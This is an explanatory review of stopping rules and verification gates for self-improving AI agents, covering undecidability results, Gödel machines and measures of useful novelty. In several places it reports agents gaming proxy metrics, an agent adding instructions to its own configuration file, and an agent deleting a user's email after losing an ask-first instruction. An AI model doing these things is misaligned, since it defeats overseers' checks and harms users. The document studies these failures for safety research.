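# Telling productive exploration apart from pathological drift in self-improving systems

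## What a stopping rule has to decide

A self-improving system is a computer system that repeatedly changes its own code, weights, prompts or memory and builds on the changes it keeps. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and prompts are the written instructions given to a language model. The idea dates to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that design more capable successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it from there to present-day agents, which are language models inside software that lets them run commands, edit files and use other tools.

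EURISKO, an early self-improving program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, generated and tested its own problem-solving heuristics. Its success depended heavily on a human user who read the output and pruned the heuristics that weren't leading anywhere. Nobody can read everything a modern system produces. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs (though not itself), can generate many tens of thousands of them in a run of several days, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of the mathematicians who use it. A stopping rule therefore has to do some of the pruning, by automatically ending a run, cutting off a line of descent or suspending use when a condition is met. The rule has to distinguish useful change from harmful change while both are still under way, when they can look alike.

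### The loop

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe a simple example in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Their agent starts with basic tools for opening files and running commands, but it can change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow and expensive. In each round, the agent first runs on a set of benchmarks that includes 50 software-repair problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its code and scores go into an archive of earlier versions, from which later ones can branch. The software then picks the best version so far, using a formula that gives half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and running time. That version reads through the archive, looks for one improvement to its own code and writes it. The next round begins with the edited agent.

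Early in the run, the agent wrote itself tools that edit only the relevant part of a file. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined. After 15 rounds and about $7,000 in model fees, its score on the repair problems had risen from 17% to 51%. It had peaked at 53% one round earlier.

The proposer is the part of the loop that suggests the next change, and the gate is the automatic check that accepts or rejects it. In Robeyns and colleagues' system, the proposer is the best agent so far. The gate is lenient, since every version stays in the archive and the software only avoids building on poor ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate for AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code. AIDE² always edits the incumbent, the version now in use, and a rewrite replaces the incumbent only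 if it scores higher on data the agent never sees. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

### Why reaching the goal cannot end the run

A search for a bridge design below a given weight can stop when it finds one. Self-improvement is open-ended, meaning it has no fixed final target that could signal when to stop. An agent that solved all 50 repair problems in a benchmark would not have finished improving, but the benchmark could no longer measure its progress. Robeyns and colleagues expect future systems to outgrow any static benchmark in this way. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, reserve "open-ended" for a stronger case, in which a system has no explicit objective and keeps producing things an observer finds both novel and learnable. They place most current agents somewhere between a static model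 and that extreme.

In practice, designers set a budget. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) observes that a fixed number of iterations generally decides both when to stop and which version to return, which are separate questions. The latest version may not be the best. The final AIDE² agent did better than one from halfway through the run on two of four outside benchmarks and worse on the other two.

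Stopping when the score stops rising, rather than when a budget runs out, can end a run too early. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A rule that stopped after 20 proposals in a row without a gain would have ended the run at step 26, after only two of those improvements. A plateau is a good reason to stop only if the capability being improved is exhausted. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop for improving trained models, points out that a flat score may mean this, or may mean that the measure no longer registers progress. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that good proposals may have become rare, or that the gate may lack the evidence to accept the good ones it gets.

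### Five pathologies

A rule should catch at least these five kinds of failure:

- Collapse is a loss of variety, so that the system produces nearly the same output whatever the problem or sample. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite a small program 300 times in succession and accepted every valid result. In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already occurred.
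- Neutral drift is change that accumulates by chance, with no selection for usefulness. In the model of Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, a word with frequency *p* is absent from a fresh batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word that occurs once in 10,000 thus has a 37% chance of missing a batch of 10,000, and if that batch replaces the old text, the word is gone for good.
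- Proxy gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, raises the proxy score without serving the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, which they usually cannot measure in full; the proxy score is a measurable stand-in, such as a benchmark. One AlphaEvolve user found that the system had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.
- Loss of earlier abilities can follow when an update serves only the current tasks, a mechanism that *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes for agents' memories and skills as well as their weights. By round 4 of Robeyns and colleagues' run, the repair score had climbed from 17% to 38% while the score on competition-style programming problems had slipped from 65% to 54%.
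- Goal drift is the gradual departure of a system's behaviour from its intended aim. Sheth and colleagues recount a report that an OpenClaw agent, a personal assistant that acts on its user's behalf, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in behaviour.

The five overlap. Neutral drift can end in collapse because chance removes rare forms first. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes the same order of loss in language models trained on model-written text. Neutral drift is also the only one of the five that may do some good. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work on evolving programs in which changes with no effect on behaviour altered which programs the search could reach later.

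Other faults can look like a pathology. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-evolving agents, reports one version whose results fell sharply, as if it had forgotten what it knew. The main cause was a message-ordering error in the agent's software, and the agent later regained most of the lost tasks. The programming score in Robeyns and colleagues' run also recovered, reaching 71% by round 15, and an 11-point dip on 50 questions is not far outside what chance can produce.

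### Three meanings of "drift"

Two items on that list share the word "drift", and the engineers who monitor deployed models use it in a third sense. Papers in all three literatures often use the word without specifying which sense applies.

Neutral drift is a term from population genetics for random change that is not biased in any direction. In Riis's model, a rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, and the word disappears only through chance in sampling.

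Goal drift often has an outside cause. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and found more of it under adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated that paper's trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent was told to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour low-emission stocks. The newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but several drifted when they continued the record of an older, weaker model that had already drifted. This second result matters more for self-improving systems, since each version may start from its predecessor's prompts and memory.

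Concept drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation the model learned to predict. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) separates virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in what the inputs imply. For a lender's model, virtual drift occurs when younger people start to apply for loans, and real drift occurs when the same sort of applicant begins to default more often. The model itself can stay the same throughout, so a drift detector from this literature provides little evidence about whether an agent has abandoned its goal. In a self-improving system, the model and the data may both be changing, and a falling score does not show which is responsible.

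### Two errors, and four things to halt

At any moment a rule either lets a change continue or halts it, and the change is either useful or harmful.

| | Useful change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Progress | Missed failure |
| Halt | False halt | Failure caught |

A stopping rule can make a false halt, which stops or rejects change that was useful or would have become so, or a missed failure, which lets harmful or degenerate change continue. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties of a gate that nearly correspond to avoiding these errors. A sound gate never approves a change that fails to improve the true objective, and a complete gate never blocks a change that does improve it. Soundness is slightly stricter than avoiding missed failures because it also rules out approving harmless changes that make no difference. Either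 property alone is trivial to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Most of the difficulty lies in judging what a run would have become. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that passing a test validates software under particular conditions, whereas showing that the agent has improved requires evidence of later benefit on held-out tasks. The decision to stop has to be made before that evidence exists. A missed failure may come to light eventually, but after a false halt nobody runs the versions that would have followed, so records of past runs probably understate how often false halts happen. How many false halts are worth accepting to avoid one missed failure depends on how damaging each error is, and change-detection theory covers that calculation.

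The harm from a false halt also depends on what the rule stops. The narrowest halt rejects one update, as AIDE²'s gate did 92 times. Robeyns and colleagues' system can also cancel an update partway through. A second language model checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can stop it if it is stuck or has strayed from its task. A wider halt ends one line of descent, meaning a version and all the versions that would have descended from it, while other lines continue. That requires an archive with several live branches, such as the one in the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites itself. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), most existing systems choose which lines to continue by testing them on tasks.

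A rule can also end the whole run. AlphaEvolve's users do this by hand when a run has found a loophole in its metric, and they sometimes carry a promising candidate over into a new experiment. Finally, a rule can suspend use of the current version, which is different from ending the run that produced it. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent, which had been instructed to ask before acting. The instruction was lost when the software condensed the agent's working memory, and the agent began deleting its user's email. The user could not halt it remotely. Stopping further self-modification would not have stopped the deletions. Suspension is usually combined with rollback, the return to an earlier version after a failure. Ren and colleagues consider changes to prompts, memory and tools easier to reverse than changes to weights.

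Round 13 of Robeyns and colleagues' run shows how much the scope matters. The repair score dropped from 44% to 27%. Version 12 had been cheaper, faster and better on three of the four benchmarks, so the selection formula passed over version 13. The next attempt was built from an earlier agent and scored 53%. Not building on version 13 did no harm, but ending the run there would have lost its two highest repair scores.

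### Why the size of a change settles nothing

A rule that halts whenever a new version departs too far from its predecessors would stop breakthroughs as well as breakdowns. The repair score in the same run rose by 20 points at round 9 and fell by 17 at round 13, and a rule based only on the size of the change would have treated the two alike. Chance accounts for part of both changes, since a score near 40% on 50 problems has a standard deviation of up to seven points from luck alone.

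Adding the direction of the change is of limited help, because a sudden rise can be a discovery or a loophole. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study could not tell a lucky configuration from an interesting new strategy, and another said that apparent progress had often come from cheating. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding agents, includes an earlier set of experiments in which a large jump in the proxy score could prompt the agent to criticise its own work. Using size as a reason to look closer is more sensible. In the same experiments, the share of cases with proxy gains but no real gains grew from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, so a long, smooth climb is also grounds for suspicion.

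Small steps don't guarantee safety. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the gate can compute and lowers the true one. A perfectly steady reading can also hide a failure. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a gate whose language-model judge was supposed to score the diversity of training data but, in the deployed configuration, completely ignored imbalance in the data. Its operators assumed it worked because it always returned a score. The paper's proposed remedy is to remove the property that the gate is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes.

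Several kinds of evidence bear on what might work better. Results in computability theory establish what no gate can do, and formal definitions of novelty attempt to specify what makes a departure useful, but neither shows how often trouble arises in practice. Change-detection theory describes the tradeoff between slow alarms and false ones, but its assumptions about the data may not hold for a system that rewrites itself. Simulated evolution allows runs long enough for late benefits to appear, though in small artificial worlds. Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code, and with models trained on their own judgments, come closest to the real case, but they are expensive and therefore few. Srikanth and colleagues report three complete runs of their protocol. Research on continual learning, in which models learn tasks one after another, directly measures the loss of earlier abilities.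 Trials of drift monitors test both the alarm and the response to it. Work on deployed systems provides long experience of detecting change, mostly in models that people update by hand.

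## Why no automatic gate can be free of both errors

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can avoid both false halts and missed failures on every possible program. The result belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out. The proof is short, and how much it matters for a real system depends on its assumptions.

### Agents as programs

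The model treats an agent as a program. Any software, including a trained model together with the code that runs it, is a finite string of bits, and a gate can take two such strings as input. An agent may run forever without producing an answer, as a program stuck in a loop does.

Each agent *p* has a true score *J*(*p*), which measures how good it is. *J* need not be computable, since an agent's quality may depend on what it does over an unlimited time or on inputs that nobody has tried. The gate *V* compares the current agent *p* with a candidate *q* and must return either 1 to approve or 0 to reject, in finite time, for every pair. Test suites with time limits and automated code reviewers fit this description. The theorems place no limit on a gate that consults a person, because it does not fit the description.

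In this notation, a gate is sound (no missed failures) if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) whenever *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, and complete (no false halts) if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Both definitions use the candidate's own score, so a change that achieves nothing yet but makes a later breakthrough possible counts as no improvement unless *J* includes what an agent's successors later do. Even a complete gate could therefore make a false halt by rejecting such a change.

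### The candidate that defeats the gate

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a very simple score. *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p*, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1; otherwise it is 0. Suppose that someone has a gate that is both sound and complete for this score. Three steps produce a candidate on which it must fail:

1. Let the current agent *p* be a program that outputs 0. Its score is 0, so a candidate improves on it exactly when the candidate outputs 1.
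2. Write a candidate *q* that contains a copy of the gate. When *q* runs, it first computes *V*(*p*, *q*), which is the gate's verdict on *q* itself.
3. If the verdict is "approve", *q* outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", *q* outputs 1.

In step 2, *q* needs a description of itself. The recursion theorem, a standard result by the logician Stephen Kleene, guarantees that such programs exist, even though the step looks circular. A program that prints its own source code is a small example.

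The gate must either approve or reject *q*. If it approves *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so the approval is a missed failure. If it rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the rejection is a false halt.

A more thorough gate would not help. If the gate ran *q* to the end before deciding, *q* would start the gate, which would start *q* again, and the gate would never reach a verdict. The argument depends on the requirement that the gate always answers. If the gate never answered, *q* would never output anything, and withholding approval would be correct.

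Adding *q* to a list of exceptions would not help either, because the amended gate is a new program with its own failing candidate. If a gate erred on only finitely many pairs, a list of exceptions could correct them all, so every gate must err on infinitely many pairs.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, provided some behaviour scores higher than another. Examples include success rate on a benchmark and expected reward in a simulated environment. Moser and colleagues also wrote their three theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

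### Search, randomness and secrecy

Theorem 2 also rules out a search procedure that finds an improvement whenever the proposer offers one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code. A self-improving system could have managed with such a procedure, without a correct verdict on every candidate. The proof constructs a proposer whose first proposal is a trap and whose other proposals are all copies of the current agent. The trap computes which proposal the search will return, then outputs 0 if it is the trap itself and 1 otherwise. If the search returns the trap, the trap outputs 0 and fails. If the search returns a copy of the current agent, it hasn't found an improvement. If it reports that it found nothing, the trap outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

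Every coin-tossing gate errs with probability greater than 1/3 on some pair, even though a candidate cannot predict a random verdict. To see why, suppose that a coin-tossing gate errs with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. It must finish however the coins fall, so on any given pair it can go through only finitely many sequences of tosses. An ordinary program could try all of them and calculate the exact probability of approval. If three of four equally likely sequences lead to approval, for instance, the probability is 3/4. A program that approved whenever this probability was at least 1/2 would never err, which Theorem 1 rules out.

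Keeping the gate's code secret gives some protection against a particular proposer, which can no longer copy the gate into a candidate. But a candidate that the gate misjudges still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past approvals and rejections. Giving the gate a memory doesn't solve the problem, because in each memory state it acts as an ordinary gate.

### What a time limit restores, and what it doesn't

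A gate can provide both guarantees if it judges only what programs do within a fixed number of steps. Theorem 3 limits each test to *T* steps, the number of proposals to *B*, and the time taken to generate each proposal. The bounded score *J*<sub>T</sub> is 1 if a program outputs 1 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. A search procedure can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first that scores higher than the current agent. By this score, it never returns a non-improvement, and it always returns an improvement if the *B* proposals include one.

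The trap fails under these conditions because it must finish the whole search before it outputs anything. That search includes running candidates for up to *T* steps, so the trap cannot finish in time. It scores 0, and rejecting it is correct. The limits can differ from round to round, as long as the procedure can calculate them in advance.

Real systems already work with time limits and finite budgets. But for an agent that acts in an environment, the exact guarantee also requires finitely many possible actions and observations, and probabilities that the gate can compute. A language model's benchmark score is usually an estimate from a sample, which is weaker than an exact guarantee.

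The more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only a single update, as measured by the bounded score. It therefore allows the chain of updates mentioned earlier, which Proposition 2 constructs. In an invented example, an agent has ten tasks, and the gate counts those the agent solves within a minute. The true score counts every task the agent solves, however long it takes. Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another.

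| Version | Solved within a minute (gate's score) | Solved later | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The gate approves all three updates, correctly by its own measure. None of the versions contains a copy of the gate, and nobody is trying to cheat. In the general construction, with 2*k* tasks, the bounded score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. Whether this decline matters depends on how much a late answer is worth. A designer who needed answers within a minute would be right to prefer version 3.

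Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. The longer test has to include old versions, as the invented example shows. Version 3 scores 7 under either limit, so testing it alone would make the one-minute test look accurate. The loss is visible only when version 3 is compared with version 0, which scores 10 when it has enough time, and this comparison requires an archive. Nobody yet knows how fast such losses can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

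### How far the result reaches

Much of Theorem 1 was already known. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever output 1. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a program has it. "Scores higher than the current agent" is such a property whenever the current agent can be improved on. Moser and colleagues accept that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit candidate, the result about search and the conditions that restore the guarantees.

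Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) had already applied Rice's theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, showing that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, along with a guarantee that the system always halts. The halting guarantee would be enough for the score in Theorem 1, since a gate could run each candidate to the end, but not for a score that depended on infinitely many inputs.

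*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to this whole line of argument. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers reason about particular programs and can write them so that they are easy to check. The paper cites proofs that an operating system is correctly implemented. The objection is sound, and it suggests a practical policy in which the gate accepts only changes written in a form it can analyse. This policy prevents missed failures but causes false halts, because a proposer that writes unrestricted code will sometimes produce a good change in another form, which the gate will reject.

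The explicit trap also needs a proposer whose candidates can depend on the gate. A proposer that receives no feedback, sees no transcripts and cannot model the gate cannot construct the trap. Moser and colleagues call this a strong restriction, and the coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built would not meet it, since it reads the scores of earlier versions before proposing a change. Feedback only makes a trap possible, though, and proxy gaming in practice can be much cruder. The AlphaEvolve run that redefined the length of a list needed only a loophole in its metric.

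The most important point for designing a stopping rule is that none of these theorems sets an error rate. A problem can be undecidable and still easy in almost every case. The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) study it for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In a common version, where the tape has an end on one side, a quick check gives the right answer for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs grow. This is because the reading head of a typical program wanders at random and soon falls off the end of the tape.

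Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that their proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions. In an "optimal" programming language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen prove in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) that every halting checker for such a language fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as program length increases.

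Both results count all programs of a given size equally, and a language model's proposals are nothing like a random draw from that set, so the error rate of an ordinary loop has to be measured. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports that on average 45.59% of the updates accepted by a simple gate were inferior, compared with 2.78% for a statistical gate. There is also a statistical tradeoff. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that when the measurements of safe and unsafe changes overlap, a gate that classifies the changes can make missed failures very rare only by approving few good changes.

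### A gate that demands proof

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), gives up completeness to obtain soundness. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function it should maximise. The search generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, along with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.

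A proof that switching now is better already takes into account that further search might find a better rewrite. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime, so an experiment with no immediate reward can pass. Schmidhuber notes that running an experiment may have the higher expected utility even if its outcome later suggests keeping the old behaviour. The design can therefore approve productive exploration in advance, unlike a gate that compares only current scores.

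The machine produces many false halts because it must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove and, with limited time, those whose proofs take too long to find. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements. Under the score in Theorem 1, replacing an agent that runs forever with one that outputs 1 is an improvement, but proving this requires proving that the old agent never stops. No consistent proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

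Schmidhuber anticipated the objection from Rice's theorem and replied that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime. Many useful proofs may also be easy, because the machine has to show only which option is better. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the time needed to install the change. He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This last point is less convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes based on tests, without proof, and so did the self-improving agents in experiments by Robeyns and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues.

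A relaxed version of the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove will not make things worse. This would reduce false halts but also let in changes that make no difference, which leaves room for neutral drift.

Even a valid proof shows only that a change is an improvement according to the utility function as written. Schmidhuber describes environments where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible. In such an environment, it may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. An observer would probably call this collapse, even though it is a proven improvement by the machine's utility function.

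Proofs about trained neural networks are hard to obtain because the networks' performance is known mainly from noisy tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical certificate based on fresh evidence for each candidate. If its assumptions hold, the chance of accepting any non-improving change during the whole run stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The guarantee applies to a declared score and does not ensure that improvements will be accepted. Wu and colleagues also bar the system from changing the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the remaining error allowance. The original Gödel machine has no such protected software and may rewrite even its proof searcher if it first proves the rewrite worthwhile.

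## Formal definitions of useful novelty

A gate that compares scores gives no credit to a change that is useful only because a later improvement will build on it. To keep such changes, a stopping rule needs some other sign that a run is still producing something worthwhile. Novelty alone is a poor sign, because random output is always new. Researchers have therefore tried to define useful novelty, and some of their definitions yield quantities that a program can compute during a run.

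### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system turns out a sequence of products, which may be programs, game strategies or research papers. The observer, a person or a statistical model, studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. After the first *t* products, the observer predicts product *T*, and the loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is. E[ ] denotes an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

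- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. If the observer stopped learning at any point, some later product would always be harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. A longer history always makes a product easier to predict.

Four invented sources illustrate the conditions. Losses are measured in bits, where guessing a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit and a fully predictable product has a loss of zero.

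- Uniform noise: a screen has three pixels, each black or white at random in every frame.
- Unrelated channels: someone switches the channel before each frame. Channel *T* has *T* random pixels, which have nothing to do with earlier channels.
- Converged system: every product is the same, and the observer knows it.
- Cumulative system: each product copies its predecessor and adds one new part, which could equally well have been either of two kinds.

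| Source | Seen 10, predicts 30th | Seen 10, predicts 40th | Seen 20, predicts 40th | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | No | Yes, at first |
| Unrelated channels | 30 | 40 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Converged system | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Cumulative system | 20 | 30 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Novelty appears as a rise in loss from the first column to the second, and learnability as a fall from the second to the third. The noisy screen is learnable while the observer is still learning that all eight pictures are equally likely, but it is never novel, because frame 40 is no harder to predict than frame 30. The switched screen fails the learnability condition because ten extra frames of history don't help the observer predict frame 40. If its channels were unrelated but equally hard to predict on average, it would fail the novelty condition too. In the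 cumulative system, an observer who has seen ten products knows the first ten parts of every later product and has to guess only the rest.

### The definition as a stopping rule

A rule based on this definition would end a run when either condition failed, but nobody could ever establish that the novelty condition had failed. It requires a harder product eventually but sets no deadline, so a plateau of any length is compatible with it. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found the same problem in an earlier definition, which requires only that something new to the observer always turns up later. They concede that testing an agent against it would take forever. Their workaround is to plot how many new goals the agent has discovered and extrapolate the curve. They consider the agent open-ended if the count keeps growing,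 even logarithmically, rather than approaching a constant. But logarithmic growth becomes so slow that a finite stretch of it can look like a curve approaching a constant.

Hughes and colleagues allow an observer to have a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to solve a vast range of generated tasks in a 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended for about a month. They attribute the plateau to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. A larger network or more tasks let the agent handle a wider range of environments, so the plateau was a reason to change the set-up and didn't prove that there was nothing left to learn.

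Learnability is easier to refute, since a single case in which a longer history doesn't reduce the loss is enough. However, the condition concerns average losses, and one run gives only one sample of each, so estimating them would require several copies of the system. The condition is also very strict, because one product from which the observer learned nothing would disqualify an otherwise productive run. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the chance that a longer history fails to reduce the loss must stay below some small number δ.

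Whether a system's output counts as useful novelty also depends on the observer. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. An observer who already knew perfect play and tracked only the program's win rate against it would find no version novel. An average player would find the program novel early in training but would eventually be unable to learn from its strange style. An automatic observer much weaker than the system it monitors would probably mistake advanced work for noise in the same way, causing false halts. An observer with too little memory has a similar problem. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the next article on calculus harder, however many they have already read.

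The loss function determines which features count. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers will study the methods and ignore the font. Hughes and colleagues require the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, because an observer could otherwise discard the real products and invent a sequence that met both conditions. They allow a system to act as its own observer, but if that system can also edit its own code, it might change the observer and so the verdict. The observer would then need the kind of protection that Wu and colleagues give their evaluator.

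### Worthless and harmful novelty

A system can meet both conditions without producing anything useful. For example, a program that only adds a random binary digit to a file at each step would have exactly the losses in the bottom row of the table. Neutral drift can therefore satisfy the definition if the system preserves what it accumulates.

*TerraLingua* (2026), which simulates a society of language-model agents, shows how hard it is to exclude noise. In two experimental conditions, the agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate than in the core condition, but the artifacts scored lower for complexity (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.68) and had little lineage, meaning that few later artifacts built on them. The paper concludes that the extra novelty was noise, and it requires persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity as well as novelty. The coin-toss file would still do well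 on these criteria, because every digit persists, the lineage is as long as the run, and random digits are hard to compress, which counts as complexity on one of the paper's four measures.

Harmful products can meet the conditions too. If a coding agent found a new loophole in its tests every round, each building on the last, the loopholes would be novel and learnable to anyone who read its code. Sheth and colleagues, who adopt the definition, point out that novelty and learnability do not imply alignment with human values, which needs a separate measure. They also show that such a measure is limited, because one product may be within the acceptable range while a later one exceeds it. In a system that meets the novelty condition, some later products will be unlike anything the observer has approved.

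### Compression progress and learning progress

The coin-toss file would not satisfy for long the measure that Schmidhuber (2008) proposes in *Driven by Compression Progress*. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Whenever its compressor improves, it receives a curiosity reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = *C*(old compressor, history) − *C*(new compressor, history)

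Here *C* is the number of bits needed to encode the history. Both compressors must encode the same history, because otherwise a move to simpler data would look like progress.

Suppose the history consists of 1,000 binary digits. If they alternate between 0 and 1, a compressor that learns the pattern might reduce the encoding from 1,000 bits to 20, for a reward of 980. After that the encoding can shrink almost no further, and the reward drops to zero. If the digits are random, the encoding stays at about 1,000 bits and the reward is zero throughout. Schmidhuber's own examples are an agent that sits in the dark and one that watches white noise, both of which soon stop receiving rewards. The coin-toss file would earn a reward when the compressor learned that each version copies the previous one, and nothing after that.

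In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded his agents for prediction error, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. Such an agent can spend all its time on noise, where the errors never shrink. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. In 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward reductions in error instead, a quantity usually called learning progress. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises a classification of motivation systems by the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, which includes the same idea that a robot's reward can be proportional to the improvement in its predictions.

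Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a recent version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One neural network predicts what the agent will observe next. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. In one test, the agent controlled a car in a valley and earned credit for reaching many combinations of position and speed. A noisy variant of this test added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

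| Basis of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but without noise it covered less ground than the other two. Its six-point lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points.

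In one run from the same study, an agent played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where points are very rare. Its learning-progress reward gradually decayed as it exhausted the places it could reach. At around 20 million steps the agent entered a new region, and the reward jumped and guided it towards high-scoring states. A rule that ended the run when learning progress approached zero could have stopped it shortly before this discovery. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that zero reward means the model has gained no information from its latest data, but this result does not cover data the agent has yet to collect.

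Zero progress can also mean that the learner is too weak. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, although a short program can generate them. A compressor limited to statistical patterns would make no progress on them and treat them as noise. A stronger compressor would help in this case, but as Schmidhuber notes, no general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. A rule can therefore establish that this learner has stopped making progress on this history, but not that the history contains nothing more to learn.

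### Language models as judges of interest

An agent can also make progress forever on things that don't matter. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that keeps learning to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations, none of which is worth learning. They doubt that any formula can capture what is interesting, because optimising a formula invites proxy gaming. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that people have written a great deal about what interests and bores them.

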